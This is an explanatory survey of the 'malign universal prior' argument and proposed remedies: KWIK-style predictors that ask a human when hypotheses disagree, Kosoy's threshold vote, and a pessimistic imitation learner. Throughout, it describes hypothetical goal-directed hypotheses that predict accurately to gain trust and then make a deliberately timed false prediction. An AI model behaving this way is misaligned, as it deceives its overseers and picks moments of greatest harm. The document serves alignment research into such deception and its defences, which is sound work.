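# Proposed remedies for malign hypotheses in idealized predictors and imitators

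## How a malign hypothesis could take over an ideal predictor

Sequence prediction means assigning probabilities to the next item in a series based on the items so far, such as predicting tomorrow's weather from past weather, or the next word a person will type from the words already on the page. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general solution, an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for judging methods that computers can run.

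In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argued that some of those short programs would contain goal-directed agents. These agents could predict accurately until they gained influence, then make a false prediction when it served them. A hypothesis like this is called malign, and the moment it deliberately departs from accurate prediction is its treacherous turn. Researchers have since proposed several defences: predictors that ask a human when their hypotheses disagree, cautious imitators of human behaviour, agents whose goals don't extend beyond the current task, learners that don't need the true hypothesis, and changes to the starting weights. All of them respond to how the ideal predictor combines its hypotheses.

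### Mixtures and their error bound

A hypothesis here is a program or probability model that assigns probabilities to the next observation. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, its share of belief before any data arrive. The forecast is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by those shares, hence the name "mixture". After each observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The results are called posterior weights.

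Suppose one hypothesis gives a 90 per cent chance of rain every day, another gives 50 per cent, and both start with equal weight. The mixture's forecast is 70 per cent. If it rains, the weights become 64 and 36 per cent, and the next day's forecast rises to about 76 per cent. Updating changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they gave different probabilities to what happened, so hypotheses that agree on everything that happens keep their starting odds no matter how much data arrives.

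This leaves open which hypotheses to list and what prior weights to give them. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes Solomonoff's answer, which is to list every computable probability distribution. The list also includes some objects whose probabilities add up to less than one, so that a machine can enumerate it. The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis whose shortest program has L bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and 20 extra bits cut it to about a millionth. Feeding a universal computer random coin flips in place of a program gives the same prior, up to a constant factor. The prior probability of a string is then the chance that the machine's output begins with it.

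The guarantees need one assumption, realizability, which means that the true process is one of the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Since the hypotheses include every computable process, this amounts to assuming that a computable process generates the data. The assumption is awkward because the ideal predictor is not computable, so its hypotheses include no world that contains it.

Given realizability, a short proof shows that the mixture's total error is small. In the simplest case, the true hypothesis has prior weight w and produces one fixed sequence with certainty. It therefore always contributes w to the weighted average, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far never falls below w. That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to the correct symbol at each step. If the mixture puts probability e on wrong symbols at some step, the factor for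 that step is 1 − e. Because −ln(1 − e) is at least e, the errors summed over all time cannot exceed ln(1/w). Under the Solomonoff prior, this bound is L × ln 2, or about 0.69L, where L is the length of the true program in bits. When the truth is itself probabilistic, Hutter proves the same bound on the expected sum of squared Hellinger distances, which measure how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones.

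So total expected error grows with the description length of the truth but not with the amount of data. Hutter also shows that no other prior with a short program of its own can improve on this bound by more than a constant.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument with examples. The prior favors shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. A program that simulates a whole universe from its first instant can therefore be shorter than one that describes a single town, because it only has to specify simple laws and a simple starting state. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person types next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning and then extracts what the person types. A fourth simulates some other universe,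 whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate ours, and takes its prediction from their simulation. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth program may be the shortest.

Xu estimates how short a program for such a universe could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Enthusiasts who compete to write short programs have fitted the rules into 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu guesses 8 more bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals. That makes 16 in all, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The 8-byte guess is the least certain, because the evidence for it is that some patterns of 10 or 12 cells grow without limit or copy themselves, which is far short of evolving intelligent life.

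Agents that do evolve there will tend to spread, because controlling more of their universe helps with almost any goal. They will study their physics, and if they find it simple, they can infer that any predictors elsewhere that use the Solomonoff prior give real weight to programs that contain them. Each such program needs an output channel, a rule for which events in its universe count as the output. The agents can work out which rules are simplest and arrange those events to suit themselves. They would do this to influence universes they cannot otherwise reach. Xu's example of a decision they would want to influence is which program to write and run next, since they might get themselves written into the predictor's world.

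The agents can also choose which predictors to target. A program that tries to predict everything competes on equal terms with all others, but these agents care only about predictors that inform important decisions and use a version of the prior that makes the agents' own universe short to describe. There are many versions because the length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the agents would gain a factor of a million to a billion, and then another thousand, on the sequences they care about, for a total advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

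After that, the agents only have to predict well until the decision arrives. The argument needs just one universe that is simple enough and whose agents are interested enough in influencing that decision. The universe has to be simple relative to the other programs that fit the data equally well, and those may be very long.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a while and then give deliberately false predictions without anyone writing the deception into its code. The program contains a universe, the universe produces agents, and the agents arrive at the plan by reasoning. This responds to the common objection that such a program must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because the deception takes extra code. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) adds that predicting data about a world with agents in it already requires a description of agency, so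 a hypothesis with goals of its own may need no extra code for that part. The honest program also needs code for a bridge rule, which specifies which part of the modelled world is the predictor's own input.

### A lead of twenty bits

Suppose the true process is deterministic, emits one bit at a time, and has a shortest program of 1,000 bits. The only other program considered is a malign one of 980 bits, which gives exactly the same forecasts up to some step T that its agents choose. (The lengths are toy figures. Xu thinks the observations leading up to an important decision would hold at least a megabyte of information.) The prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, so the odds in favour of the malign program are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) to one.

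Before step T, both programs give probability one to every bit that arrives, so the odds stay at 1,048,576 to one no matter how many bits they predict correctly. Throughout this period the malign program is the MAP hypothesis (maximum a posteriori, the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight), so a predictor that follows only its best hypothesis follows the malign one from the start. Demski argues more generally that someone who trusts Occam's razor should expect the true hypothesis to be among the shortest that fit the data, but not necessarily the shortest.

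At step T, the true program forecasts 0 and the malign program forecasts 1. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.999999. When the bit turns out to be 0, the malign program's weight drops to zero because it gave that bit no probability, and the mixture forecasts correctly from then on. But this correction comes too late if somebody has already acted on the forecast at step T.

The error bound still holds. If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows a total error of 1,000 × ln 2, about 693, and the treacherous turn contributed about 1. The same reasoning limits the number of confident mistakes. Whenever the mixture puts more than half its probability on the wrong bit, its probability for the true sequence at least halves. That probability starts at one and cannot fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so there can be at most 1,000 such mistakes. They can happen at any time, and a long run of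 good forecasts does not reduce the number still possible.

The agents can also lie more than once. If the malign program puts 99 per cent on the false bit and 1 per cent on the true one, the error divides its lead by 100 and leaves odds of about 10,000 to one in its favour. It can do this three times before the odds are roughly even, and each time the predictor gives the false bit a probability of at least 98 per cent.

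Hutter acknowledges that the total bounds suit a setting in which one adds up errors over time, but that after a fixed number of observations "they give no guarantee on the next instance". He also shows that, up to a constant factor, the probability the mixture gives to a wrong symbol at step n is at most 2 to the power 2Km − K(n), where Km is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data so far and K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. For the 1,000-bit truth, once the data reflect its full complexity, this single-step bound falls below one only when n takes more than 2,000 bits to describe. The first such n has close to six hundred digits, so the bound is uninformative at every step anyone will live to see.

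Hutter also proves that decisions based on the mixture lose little compared with decisions based on the truth, but his proof assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no single mistake can add more than 1 to the total. Demski gives a general objection to relying on this result, which is that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for choosing actions, because a rare error that would be harmless at a random moment may be catastrophic when an adversary picks the moment.

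### Whether the argument holds

People agree on the example's arithmetic but dispute whether a malign program would really start with more weight than the true one.

One doubt is whether the inhabitants of a simulated universe could control the program's output. The program writes to a tape that nothing inside the universe can read, so the inhabitants never learn which events it records or whether a given event comes out as 0 or 1, and their attempts at control look like guesswork. Xu's answer is that they can rank the possible output channels by simplicity and broadcast on many of them at once. The combined weight of the channels they manage to control must then be compared with the weight of a rule that reads one particular camera on Earth, which is hard for a short program to single out. I think this is a good partial answer, but Xu gives no numbers.

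Life inside the program may be unable to control even the simplest channels, because a cell that the program reads from the first tick produces a long record before any life evolves. Xu replies that the honest program has the same handicap, since it must also start reading at a particular late moment.

Another objection is that rival civilizations with opposed aims would cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, would not try to influence the predictor. Xu points out that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Even a hundred equally placed rivals could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, and each would expect a hundredth of the gains.

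The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the agents run inside the predictor yet must understand it well enough to manipulate it, so understanding the prior well enough to control it must take less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same task differ enormously in efficiency, and the malign hypothesis only has to run a more efficient one than the predictor does. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one.

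Cole Wyeth argued against Christiano and later came partly around to his view. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes his old position, which was that the Solomonoff prior reasons correctly, so if it gives weight to the idea that simulators will interfere with its data, people should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, because the ideal predictor does not expect to be running on a computer. People know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it. The Solomonoff prior does not assume this, and it allows for data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. It therefore needs extra bits to locate itself in a robot on an inhabited planet. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would put it in such a place, so a hypothesis that includes them can specify the location in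 fewer bits.

Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. In his view, the question is whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to state than a pointer to a particular planet and predictor in Predictoria. He cannot tell which takes more, but he thinks the pointer cannot take many more bits than the laws. Adversaria's laws already give rise to intelligent life, so describing intelligence takes few extra bits once those laws are stated, and that description makes the planet easy to pick out.

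Wyeth still lists many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, has to evolve intelligence without a description of intelligence in its program, and probably has to do so early, because specifying a very late time takes many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible worlds, must have plenty of computing power, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The hypothesis also loses weight as pivotal moments pass without interference. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is intervening. This fits Hutter's result that after an unbroken run of n ones, the Solomonoff predictor gives a zero a probability proportional to 2^(−K(n)), and so assigns a higher probability to a break on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable random day. The learning is slow, however, and Wyeth says the fear of Adversaria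 could influence decisions for many years. He guesses in closing that the prior probably is not malign in practice.

In the comments, one reader who was unconvinced by the argument proposed reasoning about a finite version instead. Take all programs up to some length N that run within some time T, give them a uniform prior, and predict as before. The resulting mixture is computable and has the usual error bound. Compared with any efficient predictor within the limits, its extra error, measured in bits, is at most that predictor's description length. Another commenter replied that the limits will usually exclude our universe, which takes a great deal of computation to simulate, so the search may instead find an efficient reasoning program with a prior and perhaps goals of its own. Such a program also predicts very well on average, stays within the error bound, and can choose when to make deliberate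 errors. It could even limit them to forecasts about actions that nobody is likely to take, where no observation would expose them.

The reply is right about the bound, and the limits help by removing the slow universe simulations that Christiano's story relies on. But the finite mixture still has the same 980-bit problem if any malign program fits under the limits and is shorter than the honest one, and we can't determine from the error bound whether such a program exists.

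### What a remedy has to show

Demski argues that refuting particular stories about how malign hypotheses arise would not be enough, because we would still lack a proof that these hypotheses will not cause harm. One might have expected to have such a proof already in this setting. A design that came with one would be worth having even if Wyeth's guess is correct.

Such a proof has to limit harmful predictions themselves, because a bound on total error still lets a clever adversary save its errors for moments when they do harm. Most of the designs do this with queries, which are requests that a human supply the answer or action in place of the system. The number of queries has to stay tolerable, because a system that always asks is perfectly safe but saves nobody any work. The answers the system does give also have to be useful, which rules out a predictor that avoids misleading anyone by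 spreading its probability evenly over every outcome.

These demands conflict. In the comments on Xu's post, a reviewer considers an AI that pauses whenever its hypotheses disagree. If every tiny disagreement stops it, it never acts, but if it ignores small minorities, the malign hypotheses take over, because they may outweigh the true one by an astronomical factor. In the 980-bit example, a predictor that ignores every hypothesis with less than a thousandth of the leader's weight discards the true program before its disagreement can trigger a query. Lowering the threshold to one part in two million lets the true program force a query at step T, but it also lets every other program of up to 1,000 bits that has fitted the data so far force one at any step where it disagrees. The number of queries therefore depends on how far malign hypotheses can outweigh the true one, a ratio that the later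 literature writes as ε/δ.

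## Predictors that answer only when their hypotheses agree

Computer scientists were studying learners that may decline to answer well before anyone applied the idea to malign hypotheses. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined the KWIK framework, in which a learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", and is judged by how often it says "I don't know".

Their opening example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three routes. Each link has a cost, which depends on known features of the link through fixed weights that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent tries the middle route, fits the most natural weights to the costs it observes, and trusts them. It then estimates that the top, middle and bottom routes cost 14, 13 and 14, and takes the middle one forever, so it never sees the evidence that the top route costs only 12.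 A learner that separates the costs it can work out from those it can't would find that the cost of one link on the top route is still undetermined, and would try that route.

The formal version starts with a set of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs. The true function is one of them, which is the realizability assumption again. An adversary picks the true function and then presents inputs one at a time, in whatever order it likes. The learner answers or says "I don't know", and only in the second case does it get to observe the true output, possibly with noise. A single answer that is off by more than a tolerance a makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below f, and must keep the number of "I don't know"s below a bound fixed in advance. (Li and colleagues write ε and δ for a and f, but alignment researchers use those letters for prior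 weights.)

In KWIK, an "I don't know" is a query and the guarantee covers every individual answer, so KWIK requires roughly what a defence against treacherous turns needs. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, provided the learner sees the right answer every round. The paper studies the milder case, where mistakes carry a finite penalty and the learner may make some.

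### The agreement algorithm

The simplest KWIK algorithm takes a finite list of N deterministic hypotheses and assumes noise-free answers. It keeps every hypothesis that has fitted all the answers so far. If the remaining hypotheses all predict the same output for a new input, it gives that output. If any two differ, it queries, then drops every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

The algorithm's answers are always right. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so when the remaining hypotheses agree on a prediction, the true one agrees too. The algorithm queries only when the remaining hypotheses give at least two different predictions. At most one of these can be correct, so each query eliminates at least one hypothesis. Only the N − 1 hypotheses other than the true one can be eliminated, so the algorithm makes at most N − 1 queries.

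Prior weights don't affect this. In the earlier example of a 980-bit malign program and a 1,000-bit true one, the agreement algorithm queries once at step T, drops the malign program, and follows the true one from then on.

The problem is that N can be very large. Li and colleagues describe a bar with n regulars, one of whom always starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is also there. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the algorithm needs at most 89 queries to predict every evening, whereas memorizing the outcome for each possible group could take 1,024. The list of hypotheses is short because the algorithm is told in advance that fights depend on one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A universal predictor has no such knowledge to narrow its list, and each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidate programs.

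Allowing even a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of queries. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows that if the learner may make k mistakes, about (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) queries are enough. For a million hypotheses, this means 999,999 queries with no mistakes, 2,000 with one, and about 126 with three. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never query. The method for one mistake answers with the majority when fewer than √N hypotheses disagree, and queries otherwise.

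The simplest hard case for these predictors has exactly one positive input among 2ⁿ. A learner that always predicts "negative" makes only one mistake, but a learner that must be certain has to query on every new input until it finds the positive one, up to 2ⁿ − 1 times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) uses this example to argue that the demand for certainty is "excessively strong". That criticism is fair for most applications, but it is less persuasive when agents inside a hypothesis could have been waiting to cause the one permitted mistake.

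### Noise, and a truth that is not on the list

If the person answering queries doesn't always answer the same way, a single answer no longer rules out any hypothesis. The basic noisy problem is estimating a biased coin's probability of heads. Li and colleagues use ln(2/f) / (2a²) flips to estimate it with error at most a and probability of failure at most f. For a = 0.05 and f = 0.01, that is about 1,060 queries to estimate one probability, and halving the allowed error quadruples the number of queries.

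With several competing hypotheses, the learner keeps a running total of each one's squared error on the inputs where their predictions differ by more than the tolerance, and rejects a hypothesis only when its total is clearly worse. The number of queries then grows like (k/a²) × ln(k/f) for k hypotheses. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) reaches the same rate for a learner that predicts a sequence from k probabilistic hypotheses. Noise therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 1/a², but the number stays roughly proportional to k. Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to turn a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise.

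The consequences are worse if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. The remaining hypotheses may then agree on a wrong answer, and the agreement algorithm gives it without querying. It discovers the problem only if a later query happens to eliminate every hypothesis. Li and colleagues also posed this as an open problem, and Szita and Szepesvári (2011) took it up in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, which allows even the best hypothesis in the class to be somewhat wrong. An efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learner (a system that learns to act from rewards), but they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

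Suppose the best of N hypotheses is wrong m times. To keep it, a learner must allow every hypothesis m errors, and may then need up to (N − 1)(m + 1) + m queries. For 1,000 hypotheses and m = 10, that is 10,999 queries, compared with 999 if the best hypothesis is never wrong. The learner can still give up to ten wrong answers, when all the remaining hypotheses share the best one's error, and a malign hypothesis can make ten deliberate errors before the learner drops it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee for a related kind of learner that chooses which examples to ask about, but the guarantee holds only if the best available hypothesis is already within the accuracy the user wants.

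In alignment research, *reliable prediction* describes the same scheme with 100 experts, where a human answers whenever the experts who have done well so far disagree. It adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything much richer than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

### Christiano's hard case

Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (February 2021) announced a paper on an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. In his first comment, Christiano asked how many times the imitator would have to ask for help.

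He imagined N hypotheses, one correct and the rest bad, about a human who always does the same thing in the same situation. There are N decisions to make, each potentially catastrophic. On one of them, and nobody knows in advance which, all N − 1 bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, N − 2 of the bad hypotheses predict correctly, and the remaining one, different each time, implies that the correct action would be a catastrophe.

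In every decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with the other N − 1. The dissenting hypothesis is usually wrong, but in one decision it is the only correct one. The system cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to query every time to avoid overruling the correct hypothesis.

Cohen pointed out that the case isn't perfectly symmetrical, since each query eliminates some bad hypotheses, but he agreed with the conclusion. If the dangerous decision is the k-th, the agreement algorithm makes k queries, up to N − 1. The average number of queries over the possible positions of the dangerous decision is about N/2. Sayedi and colleagues had already identified the general pattern that the N − 1 bound is tight whenever every group of surviving hypotheses has some input on which exactly one of them disagrees with the rest.

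If the N hypotheses have equal weight, the true one has prior weight 1/N. The mixture's error bound grows only with the logarithm of N. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

Cohen didn't think the worst case would hold from the start. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he argued, at least half of the hypotheses heavier than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as each observation halves the number of heavier hypotheses, the number of times the predictor abstains is only logarithmic in how many there were. Most abstentions would come later, once all the remaining heavy hypotheses can predict perfectly and err only on purpose, and their number would then depend on the weight of the truth relative to the treacherous hypotheses. Christiano agreed that the halving would happen "for a while", but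 he wanted the argument included in the theorem because the theorem would depend on it.

### Kosoy's threshold vote

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* with a sketch that does include it. To simplify, she assumed two actions, 0 and 1, deterministic hypotheses, and a predictor that outputs whichever action has more support instead of choosing at random. She expected these restrictions to be mostly a technical matter.

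She then took two numbers as known. The total prior weight of malign hypotheses is at most ε, and the prior weight of the true hypothesis is at least δ. Before starting, the predictor throws out every hypothesis lighter than δ. On each round, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the same for 1. The rule is:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, output 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, output 1.
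- Otherwise, query.

The weights here are the original prior weights, without the usual rescaling after each observation, so ε remains a valid limit on the malign share of p₀ and p₁ for as long as the predictor runs.

Cohen explained why a lead of more than ε is safe. Removing all the malign hypotheses would take at most ε from the leading side, so that side would still lead, and a predictor without malign hypotheses would have given the same answer. If one side has no support at all, the true hypothesis must be on the other side, so the answer is correct. The predictor needs the zero-support clause because once the total surviving weight has fallen to ε or less, no lead can exceed ε, and without the clause the predictor would query forever.

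The first part of the limit on queries bounds how many it takes to reduce the total weight S = p₀ + p₁ to 2ε. When the predictor queries, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier one weighs at most (S + ε)/2. The human's answer eliminates one side, so the surviving weight is also at most (S + ε)/2. This exceeds ε by at most (S − ε)/2, so each query at least halves the excess over ε. Since the total starts at 1 or less, after about log₂(1/ε) queries the excess is at most ε and the total is at most 2ε.

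From there, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, because both sides had some support. Every hypothesis has weight at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ remain, including the true one. The total is at most about log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ queries. Kosoy states this bound as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, omitting constant factors.

Suppose the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, so δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If ε/δ = 1, then ε is also 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the predictor needs at most 1,000 queries to reduce the surviving weight to 2ε. At most two hypotheses can then remain, so one more query is enough, for a total of at most 1,001. A person who answers one query a minute would finish in just over two working days.

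If ε/δ = 2²⁰, then ε is 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. The halving phase is slightly shorter, at 980 queries, but it may leave up to 2²¹ hypotheses. This raises the total to about 2.1 million queries, almost all of them due to the ratio. At one query a minute, that is roughly seventeen years of full-time work. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled how many queries are needed for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. He then turned to whether ε/δ is small, which he doubted.

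The halving phase can also require many queries if the true hypothesis has a very long description. With Christiano's figure of 10¹⁴ bits, log₂(1/ε) would be on the order of 10¹⁴. He suggested conditioning on relevant facts first. Ordinary data that the predictor can read would then eliminate most hypotheses without anyone answering a query.

The vote works well in the example with only one malign program. At step T the malign program leads by slightly less than ε = 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, so the predictor queries and eliminates it. Cohen observed that even a malign hypothesis with a million times the weight of the truth causes only one query. The number of queries becomes large only if a great many malign hypotheses lie at different times. Christiano argued that these would exist. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs simpler than the truth,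 since one can pad the short one with spare bits. In the toy example, 20 spare bits can specify about a million different times for the lie.

If agents inside those programs lied at different moments, the vote would block every lie, as long as ε was set correctly and the true hypothesis survived. Each lie would only use up a query and eliminate the liar's own hypothesis. Cohen thought few agents would volunteer for this, because only the other malign hypotheses would benefit, and only if the humans got tired of answering and quietly loosened the threshold. Christiano thought that if there were as many competent malign hypotheses as queries the humans were willing to answer, some of them would succeed. A bound has to cover Christiano's case whatever its probability, and Kosoy's does, but it can't cover humans who give up at query 500,000 and change ε.

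### Testing the assumptions

Kosoy conceded that determining δ and ε isn't easy, though she expected any alignment protocol to have parameters like these. If δ is one bit too high (2⁻⁹⁹⁹ when the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰), the predictor discards the true hypothesis before it starts. The remaining hypotheses may then agree on a false prediction, and the predictor never makes a query. If ε is one bit too low (2⁻⁹⁸¹ in the toy example), the malign program's lead at step T exceeds ε, and the predictor outputs that program's false prediction.

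Setting ε too high or δ too low is safe but requires more queries. Each bit of error in these directions doubles ε/δ, so setting ε ten bits too high and δ ten bits too low multiplies the ratio by about a million. Nobody can measure either number even to within ten bits, so I would treat the two worked totals above as the optimistic end of a very wide range.

Kosoy thought it plausible on its face that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, but wanted a formal justification. The claim has to cover wrong predictions too, because the vote, unlike the agreement algorithm, can be wrong. Early on, crude but harmless hypotheses may hold nearly all the weight while the true hypothesis holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the crude hypotheses mostly predict 0, the predictor outputs 0 whatever the true hypothesis predicts.

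How long that lasts depends on the feedback the predictor receives. If it learns the right answer after every round, it can make at most 1,000 of these mistakes, by the same halving argument as for the mixture. If it learns the human's action only when it queries, as in KWIK, the crude majority can keep being wrong about the same kind of situation indefinitely. The vote guarantees only that malign hypotheses did not decide the answer, so the assumption has to make every other kind of mistake harmless.

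Kosoy herself raised a related problem in another comment. She tried out the simpler assumption that following any non-malign hypothesis at any given moment is safe, then called it "cheating". A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, one model of a driver might always pass an obstacle on the left and another always on the right. Both drive safely, but a predictor that follows the first model for one second and the second model for the next may steer into the obstacle. The sketch requires the whole predictor to be safe, which nominally avoids the error. But the majority can still shift from one group of hypotheses to another between rounds, so somebody has to show that the resulting sequence is harmless.

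She suggested instead assuming "something like" the claim that any dangerous strategy has high Kolmogorov complexity relative to the demonstrator. Even a program that could consult the demonstrator without having to encode it would then need many bits to specify a dangerous strategy, so such strategies would get little prior weight. Stated this simply, the assumption is probably too strong, since "do the opposite of whatever the demonstrator would do" takes very few bits to specify.

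Kosoy assumed that querying never makes things worse, but wrote that this "can and should be questioned but let it slide for now". A driver who stops to ask a question at a bad moment may be in more danger than one who guesses. Agents inside malign hypotheses can also choose the bad moment. Late in the process, when the surviving weight is below ε, any one hypothesis can force a query by dissenting. It is eliminated as a result, but a million hypotheses could do this one after another. Christiano worried about a correlated failure in which all the aligned systems block at once. Kosoy replied by proposing to start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, instead of trillions of robots that all wait for instructions. She also noted that "the user takes action a" and "the AI takes action a" are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference.

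### Humans who don't always do the same thing

The sketch needs deterministic hypotheses so that one wrong prediction eliminates them. If the human sometimes chooses at random, a malign hypothesis can shift a probability slightly, say from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and no single answer will expose it. Christiano expected the result to generalize, with on the order of ε²/δ² queries, but gave no derivation. A square might arise as it does in the coin problem, where detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many observations.

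If he is right, a ratio of 1 still requires few queries, but a ratio of 2²⁰ would require around 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. At one query a minute, that would take two million years.

Cohen was less sure that the deterministic case extends so easily. When each error probability is either 0 or 1, a sequence of them that tends to zero must reach zero and stay there, so its sum is finite. Probabilities in between can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If a predictor's chance of a harmful error fell in that way, its expected number of harmful errors would still grow without limit. Cohen wasn't certain that this would cause trouble for Kosoy's scheme, and nobody in the discussion worked it out. His own paper with Hutter and Nanda allows for a random demonstrator from the start, using an imitator that ignores a hypothesis only when its relative posterior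 weight falls below a threshold α.

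## The pessimistic imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

Imitation learning means training a system to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. It is harder than prediction because actions change what happens next. An imitation driver that takes one odd turn ends up on roads its demonstrator never drove on, where its training data are less help, and one error leads to others. Suppose an imitator errs on a fraction e of its actions in the situations the demonstrator gets into. When it acts on its own for T steps, the classical upper bound on its number of errors is T²e. If e is one in a thousand and T is a thousand, the bound is a thousand errors, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing.

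Later proofs improved on that limit, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that they all assume an environment that restarts. A learner that drives, for example, would need a new car after every crash. Accurate simulation would avoid the problem, but many environments are too complicated to simulate. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. A relationship with a real client can't be restarted, and no simulation will anticipate everything clients ask for.

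Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator gets a single run that never resets, with no separate training phase before deployment. It starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator. At each step it can act or let the demonstrator choose, and it defers to the demonstrator less and less often. The demonstrator may choose at random, and both the demonstrator's behaviour and the environment's may depend on everything that has happened so far. The one assumption is realizability, which means that the demonstrator's policy (the probability of each action after any history) is on a known list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest a list of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, weighted by length, which keeps the imitator computable. Realizability is less awkward here than for Solomonoff's predictor because, as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes, an imitator only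 has to model the demonstrator and can be a bigger program than the one it models.

### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator does four things at each step.

1. It updates the hypotheses' weights only after steps on which the demonstrator chose. Its own actions are no evidence about the demonstrator, so they leave the weights alone.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the n-th one if wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ), where α is a small threshold fixed in advance. At most 1/α hypotheses can pass this test.
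3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns, and performs the action itself with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. The imitator queries with the probability left over, which the paper writes as θ, and the demonstrator then chooses the action.

The imitator is pessimistic in that it underestimates the probability of every action. Cohen and Hutter had already applied pessimism to a reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because more hypotheses can then lower the minimum.

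Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and three hypotheses that have so far predicted alike. Now they come apart.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.05, all three hypotheses pass the test. The imitator goes left with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.1, and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.7. If C were missing or agreed with the others, the minimums would be 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the imitator would not query. So the lightest hypothesis, with a tenth of the weight, is enough to make the imitator query most of the time.

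Suppose C is the truth, and A and B contain agents that have waited for this moment to send the imitator left. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would go left with probability 0.83. The pessimistic imitator goes left on its own with probability 0.2. With probability 0.7 it asks the demonstrator, who goes left with probability 0.2, which adds 0.14. The total is 0.34, compared with 0.2 if the demonstrator had chosen alone.

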